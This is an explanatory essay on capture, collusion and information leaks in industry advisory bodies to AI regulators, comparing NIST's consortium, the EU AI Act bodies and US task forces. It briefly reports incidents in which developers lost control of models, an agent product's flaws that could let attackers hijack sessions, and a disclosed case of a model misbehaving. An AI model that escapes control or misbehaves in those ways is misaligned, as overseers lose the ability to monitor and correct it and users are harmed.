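# Capture and information leaks in industry advisory bodies to AI regulators

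## What an industry advisory body is for and how it fails

An advisory body is a standing group of outsiders that a public authority consults but that cannot make binding decisions. Financial supervisors and medicines agencies have used such groups for decades, and governments now use them for artificial intelligence (AI). In an industry advisory body, some of the members work for companies that the authority oversees. Officials get knowledge they lack. In return, a handful of competing companies get regular access to each other and to the people who write their rules. Most of the problems with these bodies come from that access.

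Here, "AI regulator" means any public authority that makes, applies or tests against rules for AI, including government safety institutes that examine models but cannot punish anyone. The companies with the most information to give a regulator are the frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### Why regulators ask the companies they oversee

A few firms hold most of what a regulator needs to know about advanced AI. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. Most people who have built such a model have therefore probably worked in industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The trade news site SiliconANGLE (2026), covering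 the same index, reported that 80 of the year's 95 most notable models were launched without their training code.

Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the information that AI companies withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, explains that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, but keep much of this private. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, which makes independent replication unaffordable. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell.

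Those internal systems are the hardest for an official to learn about. Officials can learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, because users complain about it and researchers and competitors examine it. A system that stays inside the company produces no such information, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not for the underlying test data, so the regulator has to trust the company's description.

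Legal powers to demand more information help only officials who know what to ask for. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) makes the same point about lawsuits over AI, where the side without expertise struggles to frame precise requests and to rebut technical claims. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) borrows a distinction from Collins and Evans between contributory expertise, which belongs to people who can do the work themselves, and interactional expertise, which lets someone talk credibly with them. AI oversight relies on interactional expertise, and the paper argues that this begins to fall short as systems become more opaque. If so, disclosure alone will not end the regulator's dependence on industry, because somebody has to explain the documents, and the people best able to do it have a stake in what officials conclude.

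Governments have some capacity of their own to assess new AI products. The United States has a division that does this, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes safety claims as resting entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. However, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the division in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

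Besides forming a committee with company seats, a regulator could hire specialists, pay for independent tests or question firms one at a time. The advantage of a committee is that rivals hear each other's claims. If one company exaggerates the cost of a safeguard, a competitor that already uses it has a reason to speak up. This check fails when every company on the committee would gain from the same exaggeration.

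### What an advisory body is, and a council to test ideas on

An advisory body answers questions from a public authority, which chooses the body's members. It can only make recommendations, whereas a regulator can bind companies and often punish them. A lobby group chooses its own members and subjects, and everyone knows whom it represents. An industry body that makes its own rules, such as a trade association with a code of conduct, binds its members because they have agreed to the rules, and it needs no official to act on its advice.

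An advisory committee is in effect regulating if officials adopt all its recommendations unchanged because they cannot judge them.

Suppose a country's AI regulator sets up a council with fifteen seats. Five rival frontier developers, A, B, C, D and E, get one seat each. Their delegates are representative members, meaning that they speak for their organisations and nobody expects them to be neutral. The other ten seats go to people who work for none of the five. A smaller developer, F, sells competing models and has no seat. The council's first job is to comment on a draft rule that would require developers to test every new model for sixty days before release, to see whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

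The companies hold five of the fifteen votes, three short of a majority, so they cannot pass anything alone. But they have nearly all the first-hand facts about how testing works, an advantage the vote count does not measure. Membership also gives each of the ten pairs of competitors among them a legitimate reason to meet regularly.

### Capture, collusion and leaks

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It can happen without secrets or a bargain between rivals. Suppose the delegate from A tells the council, in public sessions, that testing finds nothing new after the first ten days, which A knows is false. The officials, who can't check the claim, cut the testing requirement from sixty days to ten and keep it there. This is informational capture, which works through the regulator's dependence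 on the industry for facts and analysis.

Collusion is coordination between competitors that restricts competition. It can be an agreement or just an exchange of competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, costs or release dates, that would help a rival predict what a company will do. Suppose the delegates of B and C agree over coffee that neither company will cut its prices before the summer. This harms their customers, but it is not capture, because the sixty-day rule is unchanged, and it is not a leak, because B and C each wanted the other to know.

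An information leak is the passing of confidential information to someone who was not meant to have it. Leaks from an advisory body run in three directions:

- From one company to another. A sends the regulator the results of a test that its unreleased model failed, and a clerk attaches them to the papers for all fifteen members. B, C, D and E now know that A has a new model and that it will probably be late.
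- From the regulator to the members. Officials show the council a draft that names the month when inspections will start. The five companies have time to prepare, and F, which has no seat, does not.
- From the body to the outside world. A paper describing an unrepaired hole in E's safeguards reaches someone who wants to exploit it. Or a member mentions a coming decision to an investor, who trades on it before the public hears.

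Any of these leaks could happen through carelessness, without anyone bending a rule or fixing a price. That is a reason to treat leaks as a separate hazard, because rules against lobbying and cartels would do little to prevent a wrongly addressed email. The hazards can still contribute to one another. If B learns A's release date by accident, it may hold back its own price cut, so the leak has some of the same effect as an agreement between them.

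### From Stigler to a stricter test of capture

The economic theory of capture goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated rules that clearly burden an industry as exceptions. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

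Stigler began from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power in four ways: to get cash, to keep new competitors out, to hold back substitutes for its product, and to fix prices. Cash is the least attractive, because new firms would enter the industry and share it. Control over entry is better. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Price-fixing connects capture to collusion, because rivals who could not hold a cartel together by themselves may get the state to run one for them.

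Industries win these favours because a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while members of the public, who each have little at stake, will not. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that the risk of capture is greater where technology moves fast, regulators know less than firms, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

As evidence, Stigler compared the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were more generous where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana explicitly set lower limits for trucks that competed with the railway. A truck that served two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served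 only one could carry 14,000.

The pattern fits Stigler's theory but does not prove much. He noted that good roads are more likely where trucks are useful, so the causation could run either way. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss object to Stigler's advice that scholars should deduce a rule's purpose from who gains by it. Every rule redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

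They are equally critical of a popular piece of historical evidence. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected this to happen, though writers have since quoted it as proof that the commission was captive.

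Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more narrowly. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. A model of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
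3. Intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is hard to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable standard, the purpose of the statute. For the council, that would mean asking whether ten days of testing still achieves what the legislature wanted when it told the regulator to keep dangerous models off the market.

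The test also shows why influence alone is not capture. If A's records had really shown that testing finds nothing after the tenth day, and outside testers had confirmed it, the shorter rule would have saved A money and brought new products out sooner without reducing public protection. The industry would still have had a motive, acted on it and got what it wanted, but step two would fail, so this would be the kind of advice the council exists to provide.

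In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai extends this idea with a formal model. The industry can spend money on winning over an official, or on activity that wins the official over and also produces useful information. Because the prospect of influence gives firms a reason to supply information at all, a regulator wholly immune to capture is not generally the best one to have. That conclusion depends on the information being good enough to reduce the official's uncertainty. Tolerating some capture looks much worse when the official cannot tell good information from bad, as with A's false claim.

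If the delegate from A sincerely believes the false claim about ten days, the strict test does not count this as capture, because there was no intent to mislead, though the public is just as badly off. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases because they think false alarms are much more common. That seems right as a standard for accusing someone. A person designing a council has less reason to care about the delegate's intent, since a rule that stops unchecked claims from becoming law works on both honest mistakes and lies.

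Capture also comes in degrees. In an invented example, the draft rule with sixty days of testing gains the public 100 units after all costs. If lobbying weakens the rule until the gain is 70, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the gain falls below zero, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or an entirely new one. They expect weak capture to be common, and the case studies in their volume, mostly of American agencies, found industry influence well short of complete. The distinction matters because critics often treat any sign of capture as a reason to abolish a rule when repairing it would serve the public better.

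Stigler worried that firms would use capture to get rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think recent cases more often involve "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They suspect that firms unite more easily behind lighter rules, which help all of them, than behind barriers, which help some and hurt others.

The older worry still applies to AI. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that established developers can join sincere campaigners in supporting costly safety rules, knowing that the rules will burden smaller rivals most. On the council, A to E would in that case be asking for a testing regime that F cannot afford. R Street concludes that private governance would be safer than public regulation. But private governance still needs someone to judge the companies' claims, and the Federation of American Scientists complained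 that the companies choose who does this.

### The trade-off between openness and secrecy

Publishing what a council hears makes capture harder. F, journalists and academics can compare A's statement about ten days with the rule that followed and object to the rule. They also need the record to apply the strict test, since without it nobody can show that the rule shifted or who pushed for the change. But publication also exposes what companies disclose. A company that expects newspapers to report its failed tests will stop bringing them to the council, and the regulator will lose the information it set up the council to get.

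Closing an advisory body's meetings helps members speak candidly, but it also hides any favours they receive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same tension in what companies disclose about their training data. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of their models, but withholding it can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material.

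A closed meeting may exclude only the public, or it may also exclude the other members. If all fifteen members attend, A's failed test stays out of the newspapers, but the four people in the country best placed to exploit it hear about it, and five competitors can talk in private. If A speaks to the regulator alone, B to E learn nothing, but nobody who understands the subject is there to contradict A, which makes informational capture easier.

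Some facts would be hard to classify under any arrangement because they are both safety-relevant and competitively sensitive. Safety-relevant information helps others prevent harm, and includes incidents, vulnerabilities, dangerous test results and working safeguards. If developer A's model fails a test, developer B could use that result to find and repair the same fault in its own model, or to bring its launch forward while A is delayed.

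## Choosing the form of the body

The form of an advisory body determines much of who hears what, even before anyone writes a confidentiality rule. A council with fifteen seats is one option. Governments have tried at least six forms for AI since 2023.

The American forms are based mostly on contracts and voluntary pledges, while most of the European ones come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

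### A research consortium joined by contract

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs the largest of these bodies. It announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and widened its purpose, which it describes as measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology.

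In its official notice of the change, NIST (2026) cites a 2020 law on AI research, a January 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan. But each member is bound by a contract called a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement. Under this agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, equipment and data for a research project, and the laboratory pays the partner nothing.

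Organisations, including foreign ones, can join NIST's AI Consortium, but individuals cannot. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the agency screens every applicant, and the contract must name each person who takes part, even informally. NIST then selects applicants in the order their complete letters arrive. Selecting by order of arrival is sensible for staffing a research project, but it is a poor way to get a balanced set of advisers.

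NIST manages the consortium, and members have no vote on any rule. Six task groups do the work. One prepares "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that NIST submits to private standards bodies. Another, which NIST is restarting, shares methods for measuring AI that are relevant to chemical and biological security. In July 2026, NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August.

Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and in return they get an early view of how the government intends to measure AI. Because so many organisations are involved, a sensible company will share little that it would mind a rival knowing, whatever the contract's confidentiality terms. The main risk is slow capture. Suppose engineers from A persuade a task group to measure hacking ability with a test on which A's models happen to look harmless. Nobody has lied, and the test may be a good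 one. Two years later the regulator cites the resulting standard in its sixty-day rule, and A passes more easily than F.

A member who spotted this would have trouble saying so in public. The contract limits what members can say about the consortium to one fixed paragraph, and NIST wants to clear opinion articles before they appear. The restriction stops companies from advertising a government endorsement they do not have, but it also discourages criticism.

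### A stakeholder forum written into law

The EU's AI Act requires an Advisory Forum. Under *Article 67*, the European Commission's online text of that part of the Act, the Forum's membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small companies with larger ones. The Commission appoints members for two years and can extend their terms to a maximum of four. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European standards organisations.

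The European Commission chose the other 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2026), counts them separately from the five permanent members, which makes 179 in all.

Choosing that many people took a long time. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, criticizes the Commission for finishing the selection nine months after applications closed. The Forum therefore played no part in the early 2026 work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems, or in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. It first met on 19 June 2026 but did not get its rules of procedure and two co-chairs until its second meeting, on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One co-chair, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy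 and Technology Europe, speaks for the non-commercial side, and the other is from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company.

The Forum writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of officials from the member states. It can set up subgroups and must publish an annual report. In practice, the AI Office has strong control over the agenda. At the November meeting, it presented the topics on which it wanted advice, and members split up to discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

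Regulators also pass information to members. The same meeting began with an update on the AI Office's enforcement activities and a review of recent AI incidents. An official who gives a briefing to 179 members should assume that the whole industry will learn its contents the same day, and should publish it for companies that have no seat.

In a forum of this size, it is hard to keep information confidential and hard for members to collude. Its weakness is that some members can participate much more than others. A large developer can send a specialist to every subgroup, whereas a patients' charity may attend only one meeting in three, so a balanced membership can still produce one-sided opinions.

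### A panel of individuals

The AI Act's other advisory body, the Scientific Panel, has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed in a personal capacity. Article 68 of the Act and a 2025 Commission regulation set it up. According to the European Commission, most of the experts work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research groups or civil society. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Each expert serves a renewable 24-month term and has signed a confidentiality declaration. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

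The panel is closer to enforcement than the Forum is. It advises the AI Office on how to evaluate general-purpose models and on which of them pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Under Article 90 it can send the Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then evaluate the model. If the panel needs a developer's documents for its work, it can ask the Commission to demand them under Article 91.

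These powers could help expose a false claim like A's about ten days of testing. Independent scientists might doubt the claim, but they would need the test records to disprove it. An advisory panel that can ask the Commission to legally demand those records has a way to get them, though the Commission decides whether to make the demand. Without such a power, a panel of outsiders knows about as much as the companies publish.

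On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models and how far people can still monitor what models do. Such material would interest attackers and investors as well as rivals, so leaks are the main hazard here. An academic on the panel may also review papers, advise a start-up and supervise students who are about to join a frontier developer. Declarations of interest, covered in the next section, help with these potential conflicts.

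### A group for regulated companies only

The EU also has a group made up only of regulated companies. It grew out of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

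Most signatories have joined the voluntary Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and convenes at least once a year. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the group may comment on guidance documents and gather views from third parties. It has no formal power over the Code or the Act. The AI Office promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The group is modelled on the taskforce for the EU's code on disinformation, which includes fact-checkers and civil society groups because they signed that code alongside the platforms.

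Such a group is useful because companies applying the same clause need the same answer about its meaning, and asking together is quicker and fairer than asking one by one. But the questions can drift from what a clause means to how strictly to apply it. The Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go further with a risky model because a competitor has already released something unsafe. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary by a civil society project, the AI Office told the companies to use such clauses only exceptionally and with safeguards.

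The Office was right to raise the subject, but it is a delicate one for rivals to discuss. If B explains when it would relax its safeguards in response to C, both companies learn something about each other's release plans. They might also agree on a convenient reading of the clause, with nobody there to object on the public's behalf. This form therefore risks both collusion and capture.

The AI Office also has to police the companies it meets in the Taskforce. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent these formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. Both companies had signed the Code. A company could later use a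 friendly remark by the chair about what a clause requires in its defence, which is a good reason to give such answers in writing and to every developer.

### A board of chief executives

Some governments appoint the heads of AI companies to their advisory bodies. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the US Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board, which the secretary of homeland security chaired. In April 2024 the department announced the board's 22 founding members, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, a state governor and a mayor.

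The board's job was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments, so company bosses helped define their own companies' responsibilities. Two months later President Trump revoked Biden's order, and that same week the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, ending the board after about nine months.

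Trump's own arrangement began on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press story in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), they agreed to put controls on their models, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board read the results. The accord is voluntary, although its text allows that laws might later make these steps compulsory. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this.

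The companies seem to have had a large influence on the accord's content. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other", and reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted a list of principles.

Trump also suggested that day that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". There is no public sign that this committee was ever set up as a separate body. It may have become the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which followed five days later. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. The AI companies are among the groups the task force consults,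 along with consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on the risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, and another official is building a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reporting may not stay voluntary in practice. After Anthropic disclosed misbehaviour by one of its models, the task force told companies that notifying the government was "not optional" (VandeHei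 and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

At a meeting on 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by the end of January. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, calls each of these an "independent committee", but each sits inside a company and is no substitute for the committee of ten. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

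Chief executives can commit money and staff on the spot, which no other kind of member can do. That authority also makes collusion easier, since two chief executives who agree to delay a product need nobody's permission. They are a poor source of technical detail, because their engineers know it better. Junior officials will also find it hard to contradict them because of their political weight. A government that wants a promise from them can get it at one meeting with published minutes, and has little need for a standing board.

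### Testing agreements with one company at a time

A regulator can also do without a committee. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small division that ABC News described. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the UK government's science and technology department and has also relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. Neither arrangement lets the testers block a release.

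The two institutes work closely together. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together the holes could have let an attacker take over the user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Sharing the discovery with an advisory committee before the repair would have been dangerous, because each additional person who knew would have made a leak to attackers more likely.

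The arrangement may be growing. In an August blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) describes a framework that would let companies submit models for government testing up to thirty days before release. White House officials had just gone over it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Under these agreements, no rival is present to overhear or contradict A. The agreements are also voluntary, so they last only as long as the company wants. Testers who publish an embarrassing result may get less access next time, so they may soften their wording without being asked. The institute also accumulates the secrets of every leading developer, and one careless employee or successful hack could expose them all.

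### When an American group becomes an advisory committee

American officials are not entirely free to choose among these forms. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups of outsiders who advise the executive branch, and Congress passed it partly because industry groups had been advising agencies in private. Roughly, a group falls under the Act when three things are true:

1. The president or a federal agency set it up, or manages it closely enough to control it.
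2. It exists to give advice or recommendations as a group.
3. At least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

A "task force", "panel" or "council" that meets the conditions is an advisory committee, whatever it is called. It needs a charter, a fairly balanced membership and a federal official at its meetings, which must normally be open to the public. It expires after two years unless the government renews it.

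The Act covers committees that the government has "established or utilized", and courts have read the second word narrowly. For decades, the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association to vet potential judicial nominees. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that this did not bring the committee under the Act, because the association had created the committee and ran it. A trade association's AI working group can therefore advise an agency regularly without a charter, as long as the agency does not take control of it.

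A court has already applied the Act to one AI body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It did much of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Act.

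The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts some bodies because of who runs them. It leaves out committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, and also those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that national security prevents compliance. Committees created by the National Academy of Sciences follow separate, lighter rules. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt the department's committees, and Biden's order told the department to use that provision for its AI board. That board, the American body with the most chief executives on it, could therefore legally meet in private.

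Other groups fall outside the Act because of how they work:

- Subgroups. Under the government's long-standing regulations, a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, and not directly to an official, escapes most of the requirements. A subgroup can thus write the advice in private for its parent to adopt in public. The regulations try to stop the parent from simply rubber-stamping the result, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether it did.
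- Individual advisers. Officials can invite twenty people to a room and ask each for a personal view. As long as they do not seek the group's collective advice, there is no committee.
- Contractors' panels. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a panel which a contractor had formed and managed for the Food and Drug Administration was not the agency's committee.
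- Groups of officials. Outsiders can attend a committee of federal employees without bringing it under the Act. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the same appeals court held that participants count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

The last of these explains the standing of the Super Intelligence Force. Because its members are all officials, it can consult six AI companies as often as it likes. It commissioned its report from a science council that has outside members and works as an advisory committee under the Act. NIST's consortium is a less obvious case. Its task groups do joint research under contract, and their drafts go to standards bodies. If NIST began asking the members what rules the government should adopt, the consortium would look more like an advisory committee without a charter.

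These boundaries are based on legal form, which does not determine the risk of capture or leaks. Five rivals who each give a personal opinion in the same room learn as much about each other as five members of a chartered committee would. Officials who avoid the committee's paperwork this way also lose public notice and balanced membership, which protect against capture. An agency that uses an exemption for good reasons, such as discussing a vulnerability, can keep most of the protection by voluntarily adopting the other duties: a written purpose, an agenda, an official in the chair and an end date.

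### The European Commission's rules for expert groups

The Commission has its own rules for outside advisers, in a decision of May 2016. They cover consultative groups that the Commission or one of its departments sets up to get advice and expertise. Every member belongs to one of five types:

| Type | Who it is | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | An individual in a personal capacity | Acts independently and in the public interest |
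| B | An individual who represents a shared interest, such as small firms | Speaks for that interest, not for one employer |
| C | An organisation, such as a company, union, university or campaign group | Sends its own representative |
| D | An authority of a member state | Speaks for the government |
| E | Another public body, such as an EU agency | Speaks for that body |

An AI developer can join as a type C member or have its sector represented by a type B member, but it cannot place an employee as an "independent" type A expert and expect that person to defend its position. American law similarly distinguishes expert members from representative members, though agencies have sometimes misclassified people. The Commission must advertise for members of types A, B and C and list each group in a public register, which also includes some bodies created by legislation, such as the Advisory Forum.

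The European Commission's rules on subgroups are stricter than those in the United States. A subgroup of an expert group must follow the same rules as its parent, report to it and dissolve when its task is done. But the decision that sets these rules is internal to the Commission. A citizen who thinks an American agency has broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act can sue, as the campaigners did over the AI commission. In Europe the usual remedy is a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate and recommend but cannot overrule the Commission.

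The Signatory Taskforce shows that a group's legal status can depend on who created it. According to the Commission's page on the Code, the signatories established the Taskforce, while Werner says the AI Office did. If the companies set it up, it would seem to fall outside the 2016 definition. But the AI Office chairs the group, convenes it and publishes its procedures. An American court applying the test of management and control would probably call it an advisory committee, and would then ask why only companies have seats.

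### Matching the form to the question

Two facts about a question usually settle the form: who knows the answer, and what harm it would do if a rival or an attacker heard it. Where the answer is a company secret, the regulator should hear it from that company alone. Where many people know part of the answer and none of it is secret, a large open body is better, because members can correct each other. The council's draft rule on sixty days of testing contains at least six different questions:

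| Question | Suitable form | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How can anyone measure whether a model helps hackers? | Research consortium | Let people outside it try the method and criticise it |
| Did A's new model pass? | One-to-one testing agreement | Offer every developer the same terms |
| Do the results justify sixty days, or would ten do? | Panel of individuals | Give the panel the test records, not a company's summary |
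| Whom would the rule burden, and whom would it protect? | Stakeholder forum | Ask before officials have settled the text |
| What does a clause require in practice? | Group of regulated companies | Publish the answer for F and everyone else |
| Will a company pay for the testing staff? | Meeting with its chief executive | Publish the promise and the date |

The six questions need different conditions, so giving them all to the council would cause problems, even though everybody is already there. Discussing A's failed test requires a closed meeting, but once the council is used to meeting in private, it will probably debate who bears the cost in private too. Open meetings would keep that debate public, but A would not talk about its failure. A single body also gives the five developers one place to influence the measurement, the evidence, the rule and its interpretation.

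Promoting the industry is another job to keep separate. The AI Office has a separate forum for European frontier developers and investors, which the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* describes as serving competitiveness, sovereignty and security. NIST's consortium, by contrast, is now responsible for both evaluating AI and promoting American AI, so a member can oppose a demanding test because it would slow adoption and still be acting within the group's purpose.

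Separate bodies cost more and can lose track of each other's work. In November 2026, five months after the Commission appointed the Forum and the Panel, the EU had the leaders of both bodies and the AI Board explain their work to one another. The same AI Office has to support all three. A small regulator probably cannot afford that. It could begin with testing agreements and a panel of perhaps ten independent people who can see the results, and use written public consultations in place of a forum. It could add a company group once there are rules for companies to ask about. The regulator would lose the main advantage of a council, which is that rivals can contradict each other in person, but it could still put A's claim about ten days to B, C, D and E separately and compare their answers.

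## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

Once a regulator has chosen the form of its advisory body, it has to decide who sits on it and what happens when a member stands to gain from the advice. Medicines agencies have dealt with this for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale, has about thirty advisory committees and publishes how often it excludes members, so researchers can compare members' votes with their financial interests. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, has more finely graded conflict-of-interest rules than the FDA. The European AI bodies are a few months old and have no voting record yet.

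### Advocates and experts

For each seat, the regulator should decide whether it wants a representative or an independent expert, who must declare interests and give an impartial opinion.

The FDA gives scientific members and industry representatives different powers to keep their roles separate. Scientific members can vote, while industry representatives cannot and must speak for the whole affected industry instead of one firm, according to FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. The tobacco committee has three industry representatives, for manufacturers, small manufacturers and growers. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an investigation by the audit arm of Congress, notes that industry representatives are exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules, which makes sense because they have seats in order to represent an interest.

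Problems arise when someone with an advocate's interests holds an expert's seat. The other members of the fifteen-seat council will discount what A's delegate says about testing, but they may not discount the same claim from a professor whose laboratory depends on A's money.

American law requires some drug committees to include a representative of manufacturers not directly affected by the matter under discussion. The company whose drug is under review separately argues its own case. This arrangement depends on having a large industry to choose from. With five frontier developers, almost any important rule affects all five, so no delegate would qualify as a neutral industry representative. An AI regulator can still copy the part of the arrangement that lets companies speak without voting.

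### The FDA's limits on company employees

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, ordered the agency to restrict employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its committees. The agency allowed exceptions for seats that a statute requires and for rare cases in which only a company employee has the necessary expertise. Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views.

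The order changed less than it seemed to, because industry representatives already could not vote. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* pointed out that a 1997 law requires industry members on some committees, although lawyers could read it as covering only committees created since then or only those that deal with drug approvals. Genevieve Kanter, who studies the committees at the University of Southern California, told BioSpace that the harder problem was the scientific members' industry ties, which the order did not address. She also saw a drawback to the order, since an industry representative can explain manufacturing or supply problems that the company under review usually cannot raise unless a member asks.

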